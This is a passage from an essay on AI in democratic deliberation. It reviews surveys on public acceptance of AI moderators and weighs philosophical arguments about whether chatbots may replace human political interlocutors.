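Far fewer people have deliberated with AI than over video, so the main surveys ask what people expect of it. For *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 German adults in February 2025, drawn from a commercial panel with quotas for age, gender, region and education. They preregistered their analysis. Each person read six short descriptions of tasks in an online discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or flagging disruptive behaviour. Three, chosen at random, described AI tools doing the task, and the other three described human moderators doing it. After each one, people rated how interested they would be in taking part, from 1 to 7, and how good they expected the process to be.

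Interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task (95 percent interval 0.26 to 0.34), and expected quality was 0.29 points lower (0.26 to 0.32). These differences are small relative to the spread of answers, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. But many people were near the middle of the scale, so the share who leaned toward taking part fell from 47.4 to 40.0 percent, a net loss of about one in six, and the share who expected good quality fell from 56.9 to 47.5 percent.

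The penalty varied widely between people. It was larger among those who saw AI as risky, and smaller among those who saw it as beneficial to society or thought it could develop human traits such as a sense of humour. The published coefficients imply that someone one standard deviation more worried than average about AI's risks would lose about 0.47 points of interest, while someone one standard deviation less worried would lose about 0.13. Someone one standard deviation more favourable than average on all three attitudes would be slightly more interested with AI, by about 0.12 points. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference.

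Mini-publics already struggle to recruit people with little interest in politics. AI facilitation would add a gap between people who are comfortable with AI and those who aren't, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call a new "deliberative divide". An organiser who balances the lottery by age, education and region would probably miss this gap.

People were especially sceptical of AI for summarising and structuring arguments, the tasks where many researchers expect it to help most. They rated AI about the same as humans at fact-checking, which is odd, since a false claim from a fact-checker does more obvious damage than a clumsy summary. Among the 761 people who expressed no interest in at least one AI-run format, 45 percent cited distrust or fear of AI, and 13 percent said they preferred dealing with humans.

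The experiment has three weaknesses as a forecast. Respondents saw both AI and human versions, so they could easily guess what the researchers were comparing, which may have widened the gap. They also reacted to a sentence or two rather than a real invitation. Finally, nearly all the tasks concern AI-mediated exchange. Only one, in which AI agents role-play other perspectives, comes close to a conversation with an AI, so the overall penalty is weak evidence of whether people would agree to argue with one.

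### Help with taking part

In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, used the ninth round of its Global Dialogues to ask 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI in community decisions. Between about 1,000 and 1,040 people answered each of the main questions. The rows of the table are ordered roughly from AI that assists a person to AI that replaces them.

| What the AI would do | Response |
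|---|---|
| Send a personal report on how a decision affects their household | 77% would be more likely to take part |
| Help them understand the issues while they decide | 50% chose this as the best way to handle decisions |
| Write their arguments for them | 31% comfortable |
| Represent their arguments | 27% comfortable |
| Attend a meeting in their place | 10% comfortable |
| Decide on their behalf | 4% chose this as the best way to handle decisions |

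The surveys asked different questions, so their percentages are not strictly comparable, but people clearly liked AI that prepared them to take part and mostly did not want it to take part in their place. Habermolt, whose agents write opinions and rank proposals for absent users, belongs near the bottom of the table.

Some of this reluctance has little to do with AI, since only 8 percent wanted a human to make community decisions on their behalf. Thirty-seven percent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives do, so some people who think AI would decide better still don't want it to. Even when asked to assume that AI was more accurate than humans, 66 percent said it should never set the rules everyone lives under.

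The enthusiasm for household reports is weaker evidence. Respondents can say they would be "more likely" to take part without having to do so, and a report written by a civil servant might have been just as popular.

The Global Dialogue seems to contradict the German results on one point. When people chose between AI and human help in understanding decisions about local services, 47 percent picked AI and 36 percent a human. The sample probably explains part of this. The project recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and 67 percent were under 35. In Germany, people with more experience of AI minded it less. The AI's role also differs. An AI that explains a tax proposal to the haulier in private doesn't limit what she can say at the meeting, but an AI that summarises the meeting determines how everyone else hears her. Nobody has put both questions to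 the same people, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

### Before and after taking part

People who have taken part in AI-moderated discussions rate them better than the German answers suggest. Participants in the American climate poll liked the automated moderator about as much as earlier participants had liked human ones. Most people in Finland's automated groups were satisfied, though a smaller share than on Zoom.

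One explanation is that experience reassures people. Another is that the most sceptical never took part, so their ratings are missing. Selection of the size found in Germany would not make a large difference on its own. Suppose 100 people would come to a discussion with a human moderator. Sixty don't mind AI and would rate an AI-run session 8 out of 10, while 40 are wary and would rate it 5. If everyone came, the average would be 6.8. If 16 of the wary stayed at home, it would be 7.1. Selection could matter much more if people who volunteer for studies of online discussion are already unusually relaxed about technology.

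The ratings also differ in what they measure, since satisfaction with a weekend covers the topic, the company and the payment, while the Germans judged only the moderator. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest observing whether people accept a real invitation. An organiser could do this by telling a random half of those invited that AI will moderate, then recording who accepts, who attends and what they think afterwards.

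### Acceptance and acceptability

Even a perfect survey would measure only acceptance, which is whether people go along with a practice. Moral acceptability is whether the practice is justified, or whether people have good reason to go along with it. An organiser could remove the German penalty by not telling anyone that AI was summarising the discussion, which would raise acceptance but make the practice worse. Fulay and colleagues tested an opinion map that raised trust in decisions even though the researchers had fixed the outcome in advance. People can also reject a fair procedure because of something false they have heard about it.

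A decision has perceived legitimacy if people regard it as binding, and normative legitimacy if they ought to. Acceptance matters most for perceived legitimacy. Fulay and colleagues cite research that losers' consent, the willingness of those who lose a vote to treat the result as valid, depends more on whether the process seemed fair than on the outcome.

A mini-public of a hundred people has to satisfy millions who only hear about it, including most of those who lose by its decisions. The wider public is cautious about giving mini-publics power, whoever moderates. *Catching the deliberative wave* reports that Germans who had not taken part in citizen forums preferred forums that advise to forums that decide. In a survey experiment that Pauli reports in *Designing deliberative democracy*, 41,428 people in 23 countries clearly preferred holding a referendum on an assembly's recommendations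 to putting them straight into effect.

Acceptance can affect normative legitimacy too. If people who distrust AI stay away from an AI-run assembly, the assembly no longer resembles the population, and everyone has less reason to accept its recommendations, even if the distrust was unfounded. Some people who are reluctant may also have a good argument. At least 45 percent of every demographic group in the Global Dialogue agreed that humans should make the decisions because they, unlike the AI, have to live with the results. Wide agreement doesn't make the argument right, but anyone who wants to hand decisions to AI has to answer it.

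Habermas judges a norm by whether everyone affected could agree to it in a real discussion, but a survey records what people say before they have had one. Their answers may change after discussion. In Nesta's workshops, attitudes to AI in public services became more favourable after three and a half hours of discussion. To find out what people would accept on reflection, organisers could hold a mini-public on the use of AI in mini-publics, with human moderators so that people who distrust AI are not deterred from taking part.

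## Whether AI may replace human interlocutors

Replacement here means that someone argues with an AI instead of with another person about a matter the two people must settle together, which is different from adding AI to their meeting. Few people defend replacement outright. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, are enthusiastic about AI that lowers the barriers to taking part, but one of their guiding principles is that it should augment active citizenship, not substitute for it. Replacement could still happen without anyone arguing for it, because a chatbot costs much less than a hall and a moderator and takes less of participants' time.

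### The argument from effects

The case for replacement has three premises:

1. Talking politics with other people is valuable only for its effects, mainly on reasoning, trust and tolerance.
2. Talking to an AI system has the same effects at a lower cost.
3. If one practice has all the valuable effects of another at a lower cost, it is acceptable to replace the costlier one.

The argument that people may replace human interlocutors with AI depends on the premise that deliberation is valuable only for its effects. Without that premise, replacement could lose something of value even if AI matched every effect.

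The claim that AI has the same effects as a person in the same room is unproven, because no experiment has compared the two. Better experiments of the usual kind would still miss some effects, because they measure only the person who talks, while a conversation also affects the other participants.

Suppose each of the ten people in the fuel tax group knows one relevant fact that nobody has written down, such as how many pensioners in a village rely on a single delivery van. If each fact has a 60 percent chance of coming up during the day, each person hears an average of 5.4 of the other nine. If the ten instead spend the day with separate chatbots, they hear none of each other's facts, however good the chatbots are. A designer could pass the facts between conversations, but the AI would then be mediating between people. Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue more generally in *Using LLMs to Enhance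 Democracy* that democratic procedures pool scattered knowledge and make different kinds of it interact, which leads to corrections and new proposals.

AI does lower the cost of deliberation, but this may matter less than it seems. Lazar and Manuali think a shortage of moderators is a smaller obstacle than most people's reluctance to spend hours deliberating. A chatbot saves people the journey but not the effort of arguing, and when Velez and colleagues let people chat about whatever they liked, politics seldom came up.

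The third premise is plausible for one person but not for a whole population. Suppose half the people in a town are willing to discuss politics with an opponent. Someone looking for a partner has to ask two people on average. If half of the willing people switch to chatbots, the average rises to four. Those who switched may be as well off as before, but they have made it harder for everyone else to find a partner.

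The remaining claim is that only effects matter. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman tests a similar claim about democracy by imagining an "algocrat", an AI ruler that governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. If democracy is valuable only for its results, and the algocrat's results are better, then people are morally obliged to hand power to it. By the same reasoning, someone who cares only about the effects of conversation must accept that organisers ought to replace human partners with AI once AI has better effects.

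Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs a reason to value human conversation apart from its results. Lechterman considers one such reason, that people would feel alienated from laws that did not come from their own agency, but is unsure how much it matters, since many might accept some alienation in exchange for a much less unjust society. The worry is also weaker for conversation than for government, because people who argue with a chatbot about the fuel tax still vote on it themselves.

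### Practising with AI before talking to people

Some philosophers want AI to prepare people for difficult conversations, not to replace those conversations. *Bridging the Divide: Using LLMs to Reshape Difficult Disagreements* (Willis, Meacham and Tarle, 2026) proposes "low-risk epistemic spaces", in which people can test reasons, rehearse arguments and explore opposing views without the personal consequences that often derail a conversation.

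Hohnen-Ford and colleagues describe two kinds of difficult disagreement. In the socially fraught kind, the two sides could have a productive conversation but avoid it because of the possible consequences. For example, a shopkeeper who supports the fuel tax and sells most of her sandwiches to lorry drivers may never tell them so. She can find out from a chatbot whether her reasons hold up without losing any customers.

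In a deep disagreement, the two sides lack the shared assumptions or standards of evidence needed to settle it. If one person trusts the government's traffic forecasts and another thinks officials invent them, more forecasts won't help. Willis and colleagues think AI can point out that the two are using different frameworks and help each notice how they are reasoning. It may also pass on information without giving anyone an incentive to mislead. People who expect an opponent to exploit every concession have good reason to hide the weak points in their case, but less reason to hide them from a chatbot.

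Willis and colleagues also hope that AI can take over some of the explaining that usually falls on marginalised people. A wheelchair user who goes to transport meetings may have explained dozens of times why the local bus is no use to her, and a chatbot could answer the basic questions instead. But a chatbot can only draw on what people have written, so it could have explained little about the "mobility of care" before anyone had named it. The wheelchair user may also want to be asked, and she loses her audience if everyone takes their questions to a chatbot.

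Willis and colleagues say that engaging with AI "will never be a proper substitute for democratic dialogue". Evidence about effects can't support "never", because AI systems keep improving. The claim would need a different kind of reason, such as a duty citizens have to one another.

*Bridging Divides and Building Resilience*, a reply to their paper in the same journal, *Philosophy & Technology*, accepts such practice as one useful tool but raises three challenges. One is persuading people to use it. Those who sign up may need it least, just as the most hostile partisans in Brazil avoided conversations with the other side.

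Skills practised in private may also fail to transfer to real conversations, because the chatbot removes what makes those conversations hard. Li and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence of transfer, since preparing with a chatbot improved the discussions. But the participants were strangers typing to each other a few minutes later, so the result is weak evidence about whether the shopkeeper would bring up the tax with a driver next month.

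People may still fear the professional and social consequences of speaking. Practice may help the shopkeeper put her view more tactfully, but it can't change how much trade she would lose in a row. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that mentioning the tax will lose her £5,000 of trade, the expected loss is £500. If practice halves the chance, the expected loss is still £250, and she may sensibly keep quiet. The reply therefore also recommends broader measures, including institutions that protect legitimate disagreement. A moderated meeting with strangers from another town would probably help the shopkeeper more than a better-prepared argument.

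In *Designing with Uncertainty*, Delacroix considers an earlier stage, when people have an intuition but not yet an argument. Unions, religious communities and civic associations have traditionally given people somewhere to try out half-formed thoughts before taking a position in public. Many of these have declined, and social media rewards people for sounding certain. Delacroix proposes that specially designed AI interfaces could serve as "transitional conversational spaces" between private intuition and public debate.

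The proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. More information could reduce uncertainty about how far the tax would cut traffic, but it would not settle whether the tax is fair to rural drivers, because reasonable people can interpret the same situation differently. A chatbot that states its confidence as a percentage helps only with the traffic question. For questions of interpretation, Delacroix suggests "ensemble interfaces", which show answers from several models trained on different data side by side, so that users can see that each answer depends on contestable choices. Communities could also experiment with how the system expresses doubt.

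Delacroix proposes this design but reports no test of it. An ensemble of ordinary commercial models might also show users little variety, because their answers tend to be alike. Someone would have to train models to differ. In a union branch, people could think aloud, but other members also remembered what they had said and could act with them. Delacroix accepts that technology can't replace meeting people in person.

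### Reasons that citizens owe one another

The most direct challenge to the idea that only effects matter comes from theorists who think citizens owe each other reasons. *Why Deliberative Democracy?* (Gutmann and Thompson, 2004) bases deliberative democracy on this duty. When some citizens make a law, they impose their will on others, so they must justify it in terms the others can understand and accept. In the chapter *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson write, "If you seek to impose your will on them, you owe them no less." They add that deliberation must take place in public, and contrast this with Rousseau's conception of democracy.

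From this one can build an argument against replacement that does not depend on effects. Its premises are about standing, meaning a person's position as someone to whom others owe reasons and who can demand them:

1. A law binds the people who voted against it.
2. Those who impose the law owe these people reasons, and an answer when they object.
3. Nobody can meet this duty by giving the reasons to someone who does not have to live under the law and can't hold them to account for it.
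4. An AI system does not have to live under the law and can't hold anyone to account for it.

A commuter who supports the fuel tax and argues about it only with a chatbot has therefore not given the haulier what he owes her, just as someone who rehearses a perfect apology in front of a mirror has not apologised. Experiments on quiz scores or warmth could not refute this argument, and better AI would not weaken it unless AI systems came to share in the law as citizens do.

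Other theorists describe the duty differently. In *Inclusion and Democracy*, Young treats democratic discussion as creating a public whose members hold one another accountable, which is partly why she cares so much about greeting. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens should not have to defer blindly to decisions they can't control, even those a mini-public has made after careful deliberation. People who disagree with a law must be able to challenge it and get a justification. In private conversations with AI, users don't have to defer to anyone, because they still make up their own minds, but the haulier has no one to challenge.

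Lazar and Manuali apply this line of thought to AI most directly. They list six values that democracy serves, including equality, accountability for the use of power, and people's willingness to accept defeat, and ask which of them language models can advance. They conclude that people have "participatory reasons" to engage with each other and can't outsource that engagement. Similarly, a person who sends a substitute to a friend's funeral hasn't attended it, however well the substitute behaves. Lazar and Manuali also place more value on a change of mind that comes from seeing the matter from an opponent's point of view.

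They also suspect that successful deliberation depends on people seeing each other in person "as whole people", to whom they are accountable. The experiments give this claim about effects only mild support, but the argument from standing does not depend on it. The commuter can give the haulier reasons by letter or on a video call, so the argument favours human partners but does not favour meeting in person.

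Much of Lazar and Manuali's criticism concerns AI that counts opinions, writes a group's verdict or votes for absent people. Some of their 2024 complaints about the quality of summaries are probably out of date. Their objection that people on the losing side can't inspect how a model reached its verdict holds up better. They are much more favourable to AI outside formal decision-making, where it could help people find information, learn what others believe and discuss politics more calmly. Their objections therefore don't apply to a person who argues with a chatbot at home, unless the conversation is counted as public input to a decision.

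The best reply to the argument from standing is that books have no standing either. A pamphlet against the fuel tax is not subject to the tax and cannot hold anyone to account, and the same is true of an opponent whom a reader imagines. Yet few people think that reading or private reflection corrupts democracy, and Goodin thinks much of deliberation happens through them.

Defenders of standing can accept this. They need only say that reading, like talking to a chatbot, does not fulfill the duty to others. A stronger version of the reply is that in a country of millions, nobody gives reasons in person to everyone a law binds, and most people never discuss a particular law with even one opponent. If the duty required each citizen to give reasons in person, nearly everyone would already be failing in it, with or without AI.

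The duty therefore makes more sense as one that the public meets collectively. Supporters of a law have to state their reasons somewhere in public, and opponents must be able to answer and get a response. Parliaments, courts, newspapers, assemblies and public meetings all contribute. Gutmann and Thompson's definition in *Why Deliberative Democracy?* allows for this by including citizens' representatives among those who give reasons. On this reading, an individual who prefers to argue with AI does little wrong compared with a government that closes the places where people can object and get an answer.

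Revel and Pénigaud (2025) reach a similar position in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, though they want to use AI. They propose an "AI Reflector" that would help each person think through an issue in private and then combine everyone's considered opinions into a summary. They raise the objection that people who never meet are not accountable to one another's views and situations. They answer it partly with Goodin's idea of deliberating within oneself, and partly by arguing that such summaries should inform public debate but never settle it.

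An AI system might instead derive its standing from the person it represents. A lawyer has no stake in a client's case but speaks for someone who does, and who can dismiss the lawyer. An AI delegate could speak for the haulier in the same way if she had instructed it, checked what it said and could withdraw it. But hardly any users of Habermolt ever corrected their agents. A well-supervised delegate could bring her objection to the meeting, but she would still miss the chance to change her mind there or see someone else change theirs.

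### Skills that fade without practice

The argument from lost skills is about effects, so it should worry even people who reject arguments from duty. DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, set it out in July 2026 in Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues' *Deliberative Muscles & AI*. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* argues that assemblies not only produce recommendations but also exercise seven capacities: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (sharing feelings and tolerating conflict), collaboration, imagination and facilitation. It argues that these capacities, like muscles, weaken without use. If AI takes over the work, a process may run more smoothly but leave people less able to govern themselves.

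Chwalisz and colleagues use a distinction from the complexity scientist David Krakauer to decide which uses of AI are harmful. A tool is complementary if people keep the relevant ability once the tool is gone, as they do with arithmetic after training with an abacus, and competitive if the ability declines. They cite an experiment in which people who had used AI for only ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once they no longer had it.

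A user who argues with a good AI opponent has to examine their own beliefs and answer objections, which exercises self-reflection and reasoning. But they get little practice at listening to a stranger in distress, and none at working out a compromise that other people will also have to live with. Chwalisz and colleagues think there may be no way for AI to complement the part of vulnerability that involves depending on others and feeling accountable to them.

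They do not oppose AI in general. They say transcription and translation take away almost none of participants' practice, while first-pass summaries take away some, which may be worth it. They describe a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, that worked in seven languages with the help of AI summaries reviewed by facilitators. One co-author is chief executive of Dembrane, the company whose tool the assembly used, and so has an interest in the paper classing the tool as helpful.

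The evidence is limited. Ten minutes of mathematics is very different from years of political argument, and Chwalisz and colleagues say that they often have to reason about a tool's likely effects because nobody has measured them. They leave finding ways to measure these capacities to future research. Assemblies are also too rare to keep a whole society in practice. Over 1,000 have been held worldwide, which at a hundred members each would have involved about one person in 80,000. If people have these skills, they must learn most of them at work, at home and in clubs, so chatbots replacing everyday arguments is a larger risk than chatbots replacing assemblies.

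Chwalisz and colleagues partly accept one answer to the lost skills argument. Calculators weakened mental arithmetic but let people do harder mathematics, and AI that takes over some tasks might likewise free people for better ones. A group that no longer has to sort sticky notes could spend the afternoon discussing its most important disagreement. That depends on the organisers, who may simply end the session earlier if they adopted AI to save money.

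### One supplier in millions of conversations

Replacement would also concentrate influence, because people who argue with the same chatbot all encounter the same mistakes and biases instead of the different ones that human interlocutors bring.

Suppose a million people each have one conversation about the fuel tax before a referendum, and one conversation in fifty changes a vote. If the partners are human and push in unrelated directions, the 20,000 changes largely cancel out, with an expected net shift of zero and a standard deviation of √20,000, or about 140 votes. If every partner is the same chatbot, and its slight lean pushes every change in one direction, the net shift is 20,000 votes. In both cases, any single conversation may look harmless, and a study of individual conversations would find equally large effects.

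Real people's influence is also correlated, because they read the same newspapers and belong to the same parties, so the true contrast with AI is smaller. Competition between AI companies may help less than competition between newspapers, because the companies' models tend to make similar errors. Lazar and Manuali argue that the biases of many human summarisers tend to cancel out, while those of one model affect every summary it writes.

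One advantage of a single supplier is that outsiders can test its chatbot. Researchers could ask it the same thousand questions every week and publish how it leans, and the company could correct the lean for everyone at once. Nobody can audit a million conversations in pubs. But this helps only if someone does the testing and the company responds. A council that chooses the chatbot residents use to discuss its plans has an interest in not testing it thoroughly.

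Relying on an AI supplier is a risk even if the supplier is unbiased. Chwalisz and colleagues warn that prices could rise or that political conflict could cut off access to a model. A town that still has people who can run a meeting can manage without the software. Chwalisz and colleagues suggest public and open models, such as Spain's ALIA, as a partial remedy, but accept that these may be expensive and perform less well at first.

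### What would happen otherwise

Whether replacement is harmful depends on what it replaces. Consider two cases.

Leila, a night-shift nurse who lives alone, discusses politics with nobody because her family avoids it and her colleagues are too tired. She starts arguing about the fuel tax with a chatbot that maintains its position, and so gains a source of objections without losing any conversations. The objection from standing has little force here, since she wasn't sharing her reasons with anyone who could now lose a claim to hear them. The objection from lost skills is also weak, since she may even gain some practice. A sycophantic or biased chatbot could still leave her worse off than not discussing politics at all.

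The comparison changes if Leila would have found someone to talk to later. The chatbot might then keep her from a human conversation, a risk Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call displacement. Suppose there are a hundred people like her, and ten of them would have joined a discussion group within the year. If the chatbot keeps all ten at home, ninety people gain an AI conversation and ten swap a human one for an AI one. Counting only the value to these hundred people, they are not worse off overall unless a human conversation is worth more than ten times as much as an AI one. If the chatbot gives even a few of them the confidence to join a group, the balance improves.

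In the other case, a town of 4,000 adults holds an assembly every spring, where about 300 people question the officials and debate and vote on local taxes. To save money, the council abolishes the assembly. It gives every resident a chatbot that explains each proposal and argues against whatever the resident thinks, and then holds an online vote. Suppose 1,200 people use the chatbot, four times as many as used to attend the assembly.

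Replacing human interlocutors with AI may bring real gains. People who feared ridicule at town meetings, as the poorest residents of Mansbridge's Selby did, can ask an AI anything. Carers and shift workers can take part. Users may also learn more than they would from an evening of speeches.

But the residents no longer hear each other. If the haulier tells her chatbot about the loan on her lorry, the other voters won't learn about it. Nobody can stand up and propose a slower phase-in, see that the room likes it, and amend the motion. Residents can't watch an official struggle with a question. Those who lose the vote won't have heard any arguments from the people who outvoted them, even if the machine's arguments were excellent.

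They have also lost a place to bargain. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that democracy depends on lasting groups whose members expect to deal with each other again. Losers accept a result partly because they may win next time, and people compromise because they will need each other later. The essay describes how American doctors, scientists, patients and donor families spent a decade arguing over an algorithm for allocating kidneys, until most of them could accept the result. In the town, the haulier might support a new bus route in return for a slower phase-in of the tax. She can't make that kind of deal with her chatbot, because it has no vote and won't need her support later.

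The essay also applies this criticism to mini-publics, since their members meet briefly and then part. Its argument therefore supports a yearly town assembly better than a weekend meeting of strangers. A town that replaced a one-off citizens' jury with chatbots would lose less bargaining than one that replaced its assembly, but residents would still lose the exchange of facts and reasons with each other.

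The same chatbots would look much better if the town had never held an assembly, because the alternative would be voting alone. A council could easily manipulate this baseline by cutting the assembly's budget one year and presenting the chatbot the next year as an improvement on having no assembly. The fair comparison is with what the council could reasonably have provided, such as an assembly with the chatbot offered in the weeks before it.

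### What each side can defend

The strongest position in favour of replacement does not depend on the claim that only effects matter. On this view, most people seldom argue about politics with anyone who disagrees, and when they do, they rarely have a moderator, good information or much patience. When the aim is learning, a capable AI opponent may serve people as well as most human ones, and it is available to everyone. No citizen has a duty to discuss every law with an opponent in person, so the public could leave much of the learning to AI and save its scarce meetings for hearing objections, bargaining and deciding. This position is compatible with everything in the argument from standing, and it is more plausible because reading alone did at least as well as talking to a stranger in Walter's experiment.

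The strongest position against replacement grants that a chatbot may one day match any human partner on every measure in these experiments. But those who make a law would still owe reasons to the people it binds. Experiments on individuals would also miss much of the potential harm, such as facts that never reach other people, human partners who become harder to find, skills that fade over years, and one company's bias in every conversation. These harms are small when a few people switch to AI and large when most do, so a trial that finds no harm can't show that a whole country could safely switch.

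The two positions disagree mainly about whether people who learn from AI will keep coming to the meetings. A town could test this by offering a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its residents for a month before its assembly, then comparing attendance between the two halves. With 2,000 adults in each half and a usual attendance of 7.5 percent, about 150 people from each half would come, and the experiment could reliably detect a difference of around 47 people between them.
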